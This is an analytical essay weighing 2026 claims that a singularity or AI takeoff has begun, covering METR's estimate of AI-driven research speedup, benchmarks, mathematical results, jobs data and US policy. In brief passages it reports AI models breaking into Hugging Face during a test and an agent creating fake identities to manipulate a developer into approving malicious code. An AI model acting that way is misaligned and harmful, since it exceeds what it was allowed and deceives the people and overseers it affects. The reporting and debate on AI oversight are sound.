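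Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, quotes Altman's December prediction that the next generation of models, given a great deal of computing power and "a data loop of some sort", will invent things that were previously impossible to invent. His examples range from video games to chips, and perhaps to space elevators. He also told his hosts that it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, and Sanders reports that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. According to APPSO's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he said that history was no longer a reliable guide. This is the event horizon meaning of the singularity, a claim about what people can know, whereas in 2025 his meaning had been closer to the intelligence explosion.

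"Eve" implies a short deadline for the claim, though not a specific date. If the models of 2027 have all the computing power Altman describes but produce nothing that human teams could not have invented, his December claim will have been wrong.

### Clark's test for himself

Clark's definition is the clearest of the four, and it is testable. In his IMF lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", he predicted that AI would end half a century of falling research productivity and speed up science as a whole in the coming years. If research productivity is still falling in the early 2030s across fields such as drugs and materials, the singularity as he defines it had not begun by 2026.

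Clark's evidence is strongest for work done on a computer. In mathematics he cited the Navier–Stokes solution, and in software he said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also cited viruses that researchers had designed with AI, drugs that were still in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and a drug in a trial may fail. His examples fit his prediction that science will speed up, but they do not yet show that science as a whole has done so.

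He was also slightly more careful in writing. On stage he said that the singularity is here, but in his introduction to the printed lecture he wrote that we are in its "early stages" and granted that people may quibble over the details.

### Marcus's reply

In August 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to that summer's claims about the singularity in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He began by arguing that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job, and that Altman was "simply aping" Musk, who had been talking this way since 2017. That is a reason to trust their claims less, but it is not evidence about whether the singularity has begun.

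His main complaint was that, so far as he knew, none of them had defined the term and nobody except him had even asked them to. He therefore went through the definitions he could find and argued that AI did not meet any of them:

- **An age of abundance.** Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis keep promising one, but it has not come. Employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring people again, which Marcus calls the "Klarna Effect".
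- **Technology beyond human control.** People can still switch AI off, and it is mainly greed that stops them. A human at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and either a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it.
- **Humans merging with AI.** Kurzweil expects people to become much smarter through links between brains and computers. That has clearly not happened.
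- **A future that nobody can see into.** Marcus does not think we have reached that point either.
- **Good's ultraintelligent machine.** It would have to surpass the best humans at everything. Marcus had listed ten tasks for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count AI could do no more than two of them.

Marcus does not rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it probably won't arrive this decade, and he warns that it could escape control unless work on AI safety improves greatly. He doubts, however, that our descendants will identify any single moment as the singularity, because he thinks intelligence has many dimensions, with fast progress on some and slow on others. "What Demis said – foothills – is safer," he concluded.

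Marcus was only partly right that nobody defines the term. Hassabis had loosely defined it in May, and Musk had defined it in January. Clark defined it two months after Marcus wrote. The complaint best fits Altman, who has now made three claims about the singularity without defining it.

Marcus's point about abundance still holds, because Altman himself placed the abundance in the future when he spoke in December of a society that is going to get much richer.

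Marcus showed that people can stop AI systems, but keeping them within bounds while they run is harder. A human started the OpenAI test, but nobody told the models to break into another company. In the same month as Marcus's reply, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that, in an unusually permissive test, an Anthropic agent had created fake identities and tried to manipulate a real software developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted, and neither case shows that AI has passed beyond human control in the sense Marcus was discussing. He acknowledged that control of AI was poor but said this was not new.

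The cryptographic findings of December 5 are the best evidence against his view that we can still see ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. Cryptographers, who are used to safety margins of decades, could not see as far ahead as they had thought. APPSO reports that eight technology companies have now brought forward their move to newer encryption to the first half of 2027. But these companies could still set a new date and plan for it, so the future had not become impossible to foresee.

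AI has made progress toward Good's machine since August, for example with the Navier–Stokes solution in September. Marcus's count of two tasks predates some of the year's most striking results. But his conclusion holds, because a system that beats every mathematician and still cannot do some ordinary office jobs is not Good's machine.

He is right that "foothills" is safer, because it implies only that a steep rise lies ahead. That also makes it less informative. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 and someone who expects it in 2029 could both call 2026 the foothills. Hassabis's claim is informative because of the date and test he added.

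### What the speakers stand to gain or lose

All four speakers lead or helped to found companies that sell AI, and they benefit if investors believe that a great change is close. Musk's timing was the most convenient. His January podcast coincided with the closing of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. In February his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal valued at $1.25 trillion, as Fortune reported, ahead of a stock market listing. The news site Electrek (2026), which follows Tesla closely, saw his AI claims as an attempt to link the carmaker to the enthusiasm for AI while its sales and earnings fell. Musk did back a call for a six-month pause in AI development, but that was in 2023, almost three years before he announced the singularity.

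Hassabis spoke at a Google product launch. In the same month Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also leads, raised $2.1 billion. He is unusually open about commercial motives, and told his Stanford audience that some of the industry's messages might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. He also thought some of his peers were far too certain. He said he would have preferred scientists to build AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps ten years later. This is an unusual wish to hear from a company racing to build AGI, as Google still is.

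Clark warned his IMF audience of peril, and in his introduction he wrote of his own "culpability" as one of the people causing the change. Amodei has gone further and proposed that the government have the power to block the release of unsafe AI, including Anthropic's.

Altman has the most to lose from the limits he now proposes. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. A week later Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that its speed and extent would have to be limited. He described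 himself as a natural accelerationist who had reached this conclusion with regret.

The proposal would hold OpenAI back less than it may seem to. The limits would also apply to its rivals, so none could overtake it by ignoring them, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The same statement calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Still, the proposal departs from what Altman wrote in June 2025, that we are past the event horizon. An event horizon is a point of no return, but limits on self-improvement are worth proposing only if people can still decide how far it goes.

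## Does the evidence of 2026 show that a takeoff has begun?

A takeoff would probably show up first inside AI laboratories, then in other sciences and last in the wider economy. The evidence of 2026 fits that order, with a good deal of it in AI research, dramatic results in mathematics, and little so far in national statistics.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They studied benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's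 models for free. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only tasks that someone can define clearly and grade.

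To compare the pace of progress in two periods, METR needed a scale of ability. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to turn results on many benchmarks into one number per model. The method, item response theory, also lets examiners compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The predicted score is

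score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 percent and a model two units better scores 88 percent. A computer then fits C, D and α to all the known results. This puts old benchmarks that every model now passes on the same scale as new ones that most models fail, as long as some models have taken both. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's scores with Epoch's.

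A scale like this has no natural unit, so whether a model's latest gain is larger than the previous one depends partly on how far apart the method places the benchmarks in difficulty. METR got quite different answers under different assumptions.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
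| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Most of the alternatives in the third row fit the data about as well as the main analysis. METR suggests two reasons for the lower figure in the last row: the method may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a period of slow progress before late 2025, which would make any later recovery look like acceleration.

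A change in slope and a single jump can look alike when there are few data points. The scores of Anthropic's public models alone can be read as one jump, when its larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at the old rate, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make this reading hard to defend. A mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. The difference matters because a company can make one jump by training a much larger model, while an intelligence explosion requires the slope to keep rising.

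### How much of the gain comes from AI?

Progress on the index has accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around the time companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to those models. So METR had to establish the cause of Anthropic's faster progress as well as the speedup itself.

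METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. For October 2026, METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

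One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes an experiment 12 times faster may still wait a week for the result.

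The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." The 80 percent figure is the hardest to check, because Anthropic withheld the reasons for it.

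Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want that evidence. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might well be higher. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a speedup by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

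### More agents, more code

OpenAI published data about itself in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), where it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) also reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research department was running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (机器之心, 2026) adds that the median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and that the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth.

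An agent day is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them amount to roughly one agent per researcher working around the clock. The figure measures an input, not how much the agent got done. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because research has many possible bottlenecks. In a second post under the same title, on November 18, OpenAI separated inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, such as experiments and scores on its own version of the capabilities index. It also described the agents' performance as uneven.

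Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as before, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption that a line is worth as much is doubtful, because an AI can write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 40.

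### Can AI choose the right experiment?

If AI writes the code for every experiment in minutes, progress depends on which experiments people or machines choose to run. Researchers call the skill of choosing them "taste", and several teams tried to measure it in 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most careful of these studies, separated taste from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI model, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and each allows 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each, and the best attempt at each task became the standard. If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours and the expert took 40, the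 model gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the model's estimated chance of a singularity driven by research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 percent.

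But the same runs show no acceleration by another measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores, the models had improved at a steady pace since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The recent models reach an expert's result much sooner but then do not improve on it much. Which measure matters more depends on what limits research. A laboratory short of chips gains a great deal from reaching the same answer in half the time, while one short of ideas gains less. Jaffe and Sherburn also acknowledge that the tasks may make the models look better than they are, because they were easy to check and gave quick feedback.

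Models do worse on tasks that have no score to optimize. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The test is harsh because it counts a good idea as a miss if nobody happened to pursue it.

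On November 20 METR reached a similar result with its own tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurement of the length of tasks AI can complete. On the original tasks, that length had been doubling every four months. The team added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities kept improving exponentially. In one new task the models had to design AI evaluations, which is METR's own work, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely cause of these weak results is the training method, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best when a computer can check them.

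### Cotra and Naam on the strength of the loop

The day after METR's assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the doubling implied something larger. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument runs from overall progress back to the researchers:

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If each used to supply half, and compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. With a larger share for software, the factor is nearer 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
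2. Better software takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, doubling the speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the gain in labor has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and notes that the figure is close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the staff's figure comes from emoji and Cotra's comes from an assumption chosen for its simplicity.

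Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. The pace took about 12 months to double. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the pace becomes infinite on paper 12 months after that first doubling. If each takes another 12 months, progress is still extraordinarily fast, but the pace never becomes infinite.

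Naam had reached nearly the opposite view in September, when he calculated that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. At the strength he estimated, an improvement worth 100 units leads to another 10 to 20, those lead to another 1 to 4, and the total never passes 125. Naam still expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down.

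Cotra and Naam both accept that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about how far the additional research produced by one improvement in AI will offset the added difficulty of the next. Cotra's extrapolation assumes that it will more than offset the difficulty, while Naam's calculation assumes that it will offset a tenth to a fifth of it. The runaway condition is that the research more than offsets the difficulty, which in Naam's terms means that the strength of the loop is above 1.

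METR's figures give a rough idea of the strength. Suppose AI's contribution to progress is proportional to the pace of progress. With a pace of 2, of which 1.2 would have happened without AI, AI contributes 0.8, so the strength is 0.8/2, or 0.4.

| True pace, if AI caused 80 percent of the gain | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.23 | 4.4 times |
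| 2 times | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

METR's assessment shifts the evidence toward Cotra's view but does not fully support it. It undercuts Naam's observation that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration, at least for Anthropic, and his estimate of the loop now looks too low unless the true pace is near the bottom of METR's range. But none of these values reaches 1. The calculation also assumes that the pace has settled, which may not be true. The loop may be stronger than the table shows if the pace is still rising, but it is weaker if part of the gain came from tools that researchers can adopt only once.

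The November 20 update points to the opposite conclusion. To make researchers ten times more productive, AI has to take over at least nine tenths of their old workload. Any further gain has to come from the last tenth, and much of that is probably the kind of judgment at which METR found the models weak. TasteVal suggests that AI is learning part of that judgment fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

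A second measurement would help settle the matter. If Anthropic is still moving at about twice the old pace in October 2027, the acceleration of 2026 was a single step. If it is moving at four times that pace because of AI, Naam's estimate will be very hard to defend.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Outside the laboratories' own work, the most striking evidence is in mathematics. On October 6, soon after its Navier–Stokes solution, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns problems whose best answer takes too long to find, so programmers settle for a good one. An example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing even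 slightly more is as hard as finding the best answer.

In November an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The VP ≠ VNP proofs concern two quantities computed from a table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a larger table quickly because the minus signs let most of the terms cancel. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if the program can only add and multiply.

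Measuring the rate of discovery takes more than a few famous theorems. In August, before any of these four results, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected all the public counts of discoveries they could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They used AI agents to gather and analyze the data, and they warn that mistakes probably remain. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds a sharp acceleration in one field, a probable one in another and none in a third.

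The sharp one is in security flaws in software:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 |

Some of the rise may come from people spending more on looking for flaws. The additional flaws are also less serious on average, and the number that criminals and spies are known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the total.

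Cunningham and Rush found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but they had trouble measuring it. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July, up from 377 in January, though the number of papers doesn't measure the number of discoveries. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. Cunningham and Rush thought the seven Millennium Prize problems were too few to show a trend, because mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. AI has since solved two more within about three months, which makes the case for acceleration in mathematics much stronger than it was in August.

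The third field is optimization, where people compete to make a program faster or better. Progress there has not sped up. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013 and is still improving at that rate. In the nanoGPT contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. AI had made five contributions by August, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. This result deserves more attention than it gets, because the self-improvement loop requires more efficient training. Cunningham and Rush find the lack of acceleration puzzling. They think AI companies may well be finding such improvements and keeping them secret, which would fit METR's later findings at Anthropic.

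The signs are weaker for science as a whole. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers posted to arXiv up to June. The number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before ChatGPT, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer. Each author appeared on more papers, but mostly because teams had grown. The data do not cover the year's best results, which came in the autumn, but they make it unlikely that the typical scientist was already producing much more by the summer.

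Mathematics may be the easiest science to speed up. A computer can check a proof line by line, as it did for the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP. The work also needs no laboratory, patients or permits, whereas a biologist testing a hypothesis still has to wait for cells to grow.

### Work, jobs and money

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether AI could do people's jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

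Going from one project in 40 to two in five in 13 months is very fast, and these projects are more like ordinary work than most benchmarks are. But a client who hired Fable 5.2 would still get inferior work more often than not, and would have to check every result to know which ones were good enough. Checking takes time, so while failures are common, the value to the client rises more slowly than the score.

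Employment figures show small changes in occupations exposed to AI. Revelio Labs, which analyzes workforce data, reported in October that the world's call centers employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. But in the Philippines, the industry association counted about 60,000 additional jobs in call centers and related firms in 2025. Chatbots handle many of the same questions as call center workers, so employment should have fallen much more steeply if AI were already replacing people on a large scale.

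AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment so far, so it cannot have changed economy-wide productivity, which is output divided by labor, by much either. This does not contradict METR's findings, because a few thousand people at Anthropic could work ten times faster without visibly affecting the output of a country with more than 150 million workers.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, rather than from growth feeding on itself. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts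 with 1 and grows tenfold a year, their total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. The total's annual growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.9-fold, although neither company has sped up.

The sums are also still small relative to the world economy. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is about a tenth of 1 percent of world output. If that figure grew eightfold in each of the next two years, it would reach around 5 percent, which economists could detect without special tests.

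### Which singularity does this support?

The evidence best supports the singularity in the sense of accelerating change, but only in AI research and mathematics. In Clark's version, people struggle to keep up with science. Some mathematicians already had that experience in 2026, but it has not yet reached medicine or materials science. There is no evidence of the faster growth in output that an economist might mean by the term.

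The evidence supports the first step of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The speedup is probably large for individual researchers and much smaller for progress overall. Good's argument also requires the better AI to speed up the next round of research by at least as much, which nobody has yet shown. Altman's claim in June 2025 that a takeoff had started was vague, but AI's contribution to AI research has grown considerably since then, which gives the claim some support.

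AI research offers some support for the event horizon as a limit on foresight. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year. People who misjudge the present by that much cannot predict far ahead. But they could still measure the acceleration they had misjudged, and argue over it.

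No evidence from 2026 suggests that the singularity has happened, if the term means the arrival of general superintelligence. AI has come much of the way toward that level in mathematics, but the best system still falls short of a paid professional on 59 percent of freelance projects.

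## Have such claims moved governments to act?

Hassabis made his "foothills" remark in May 2026 partly to get governments to prepare more urgently. Over the next six months, the US government forced one company to withdraw its best models, members of Congress wrote several AI safety bills, and California's governor proposed giving the state power to shut down dangerous AI. But AI also became more capable in those months, and AI agents broke into other companies' computers, so governments had other reasons to act.

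| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Hassabis's "foothills" remark | Talk |
| Early June | White House order on voluntary testing; first draft of a House bill | Government measure, draft bill |
| June 12 | Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Government measure |
| July 14 | Hassabis proposes a standards body | Talk, with a plan |
| By July 23 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | Incident |
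| July 23 | FRONTIER Act and "kill switch" bill | Bills |
| September 3 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act announced | Bill |
| September 15 | OpenAI confirms joint work on a standards body | Company plan |
| Early November | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | Measurement |
| November 18–19 | California's proposals; revised FRONTIER Act | Proposals |

### The June order and the freeze on Anthropic's models

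The Trump administration took a hands-off approach to AI until a wave of alarm about Anthropic's most powerful models ("the Mythos scare" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). In early June the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order came about two weeks after Hassabis's remark, which is very little time to draft an executive order.

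On June 12 the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models overnight. Anthropic negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure to follow, and got the models back on July 1. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI first offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted, then released it to the public in July after testing with the Commerce Department. The Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. No other measure in the table has kept a model off the market. The controls targeted particular models, and a new capability is much more likely to have prompted them than anything Hassabis said.

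Self-improvement was also on Washington's agenda by June. OpenAI published a policy blueprint the day after the executive order, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), and Altman met congressional leaders that week. The blueprint would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. It would also write several state AI laws into federal law and then bar states from making their own. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, separately urged federal agencies to evaluate AI that can improve itself without human oversight, according to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*.

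The blueprint is also only talk, but legislators can do more with it than with Altman's line about the event horizon and his claim that "the takeoff has started". A request for a named office to measure something specific can go straight into a bill. But Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the office was thought to have lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. In early November, the government still would not say how its voluntary testing worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

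### Hassabis's standards body

The best case that such claims influence governments begins on July 14, when Hassabis published his proposals in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He opened by writing that AGI was probably a few years away and repeating the line about the foothills. He then proposed a US standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the industry and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

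His version for AI would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer as a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, for signs of deception, and for attempts to get around safety measures. It updates the tests perhaps every quarter, and in time writes secret ones that the labs can't train for.
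4. Once the tests have proved themselves, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone may deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, and exempt everything below the thresholds. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, with a board made up mostly of independent experts.

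Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a plan of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the president's chief of staff was considering it. Three days is too short for a government to write such a plan, so the essay can't have prompted it, but Hassabis's private briefings might have. He had spent months explaining the idea to the administration, rival lab leaders and European officials before he published anything, and he said the signals from the administration were "very positive".

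Governments also influenced the people making such claims. Hassabis called the June action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call", because it showed that Washington needed something more robust than improvised orders. His essay proposes a voluntary review of up to 30 days, as did the executive order issued six weeks earlier. He may have suggested the review in his briefings or taken it from the order. He was not the first that summer to suggest slowing down. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) notes that his proposal followed "Plan A", a blueprint by several influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international coordination.

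Endorsements came quickly and from people who rarely agree. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, among the supporters. Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation, which suggests why some people distrusted the plan.

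### The critics

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, objected that the scheme was voluntary. He understood the practical reasons for this, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis said that formal requirements could quickly follow once the tests worked, but did not specify who would decide that they worked, or by when.

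Other critics thought a body funded by the labs would be lenient with them. Some of FINRA's record supports this concern. FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages as "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found that it did not apply the label to any in the first year. SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that the fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

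Three former officials and policy specialists made the most useful criticism in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought the FINRA model could be reasonable but worried about details Hassabis had left open. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the results badly damaged public trust. To avoid a repeat, they would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money out of writing the standards. They also warned that examiners who test every frontier model before release would hold national security secrets that foreign spies want, a problem FINRA never had because stockbrokers' books don't contain such secrets.

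Kahn adds that rules on selling a model in the US do not cover one that a foreign government builds for its own army.

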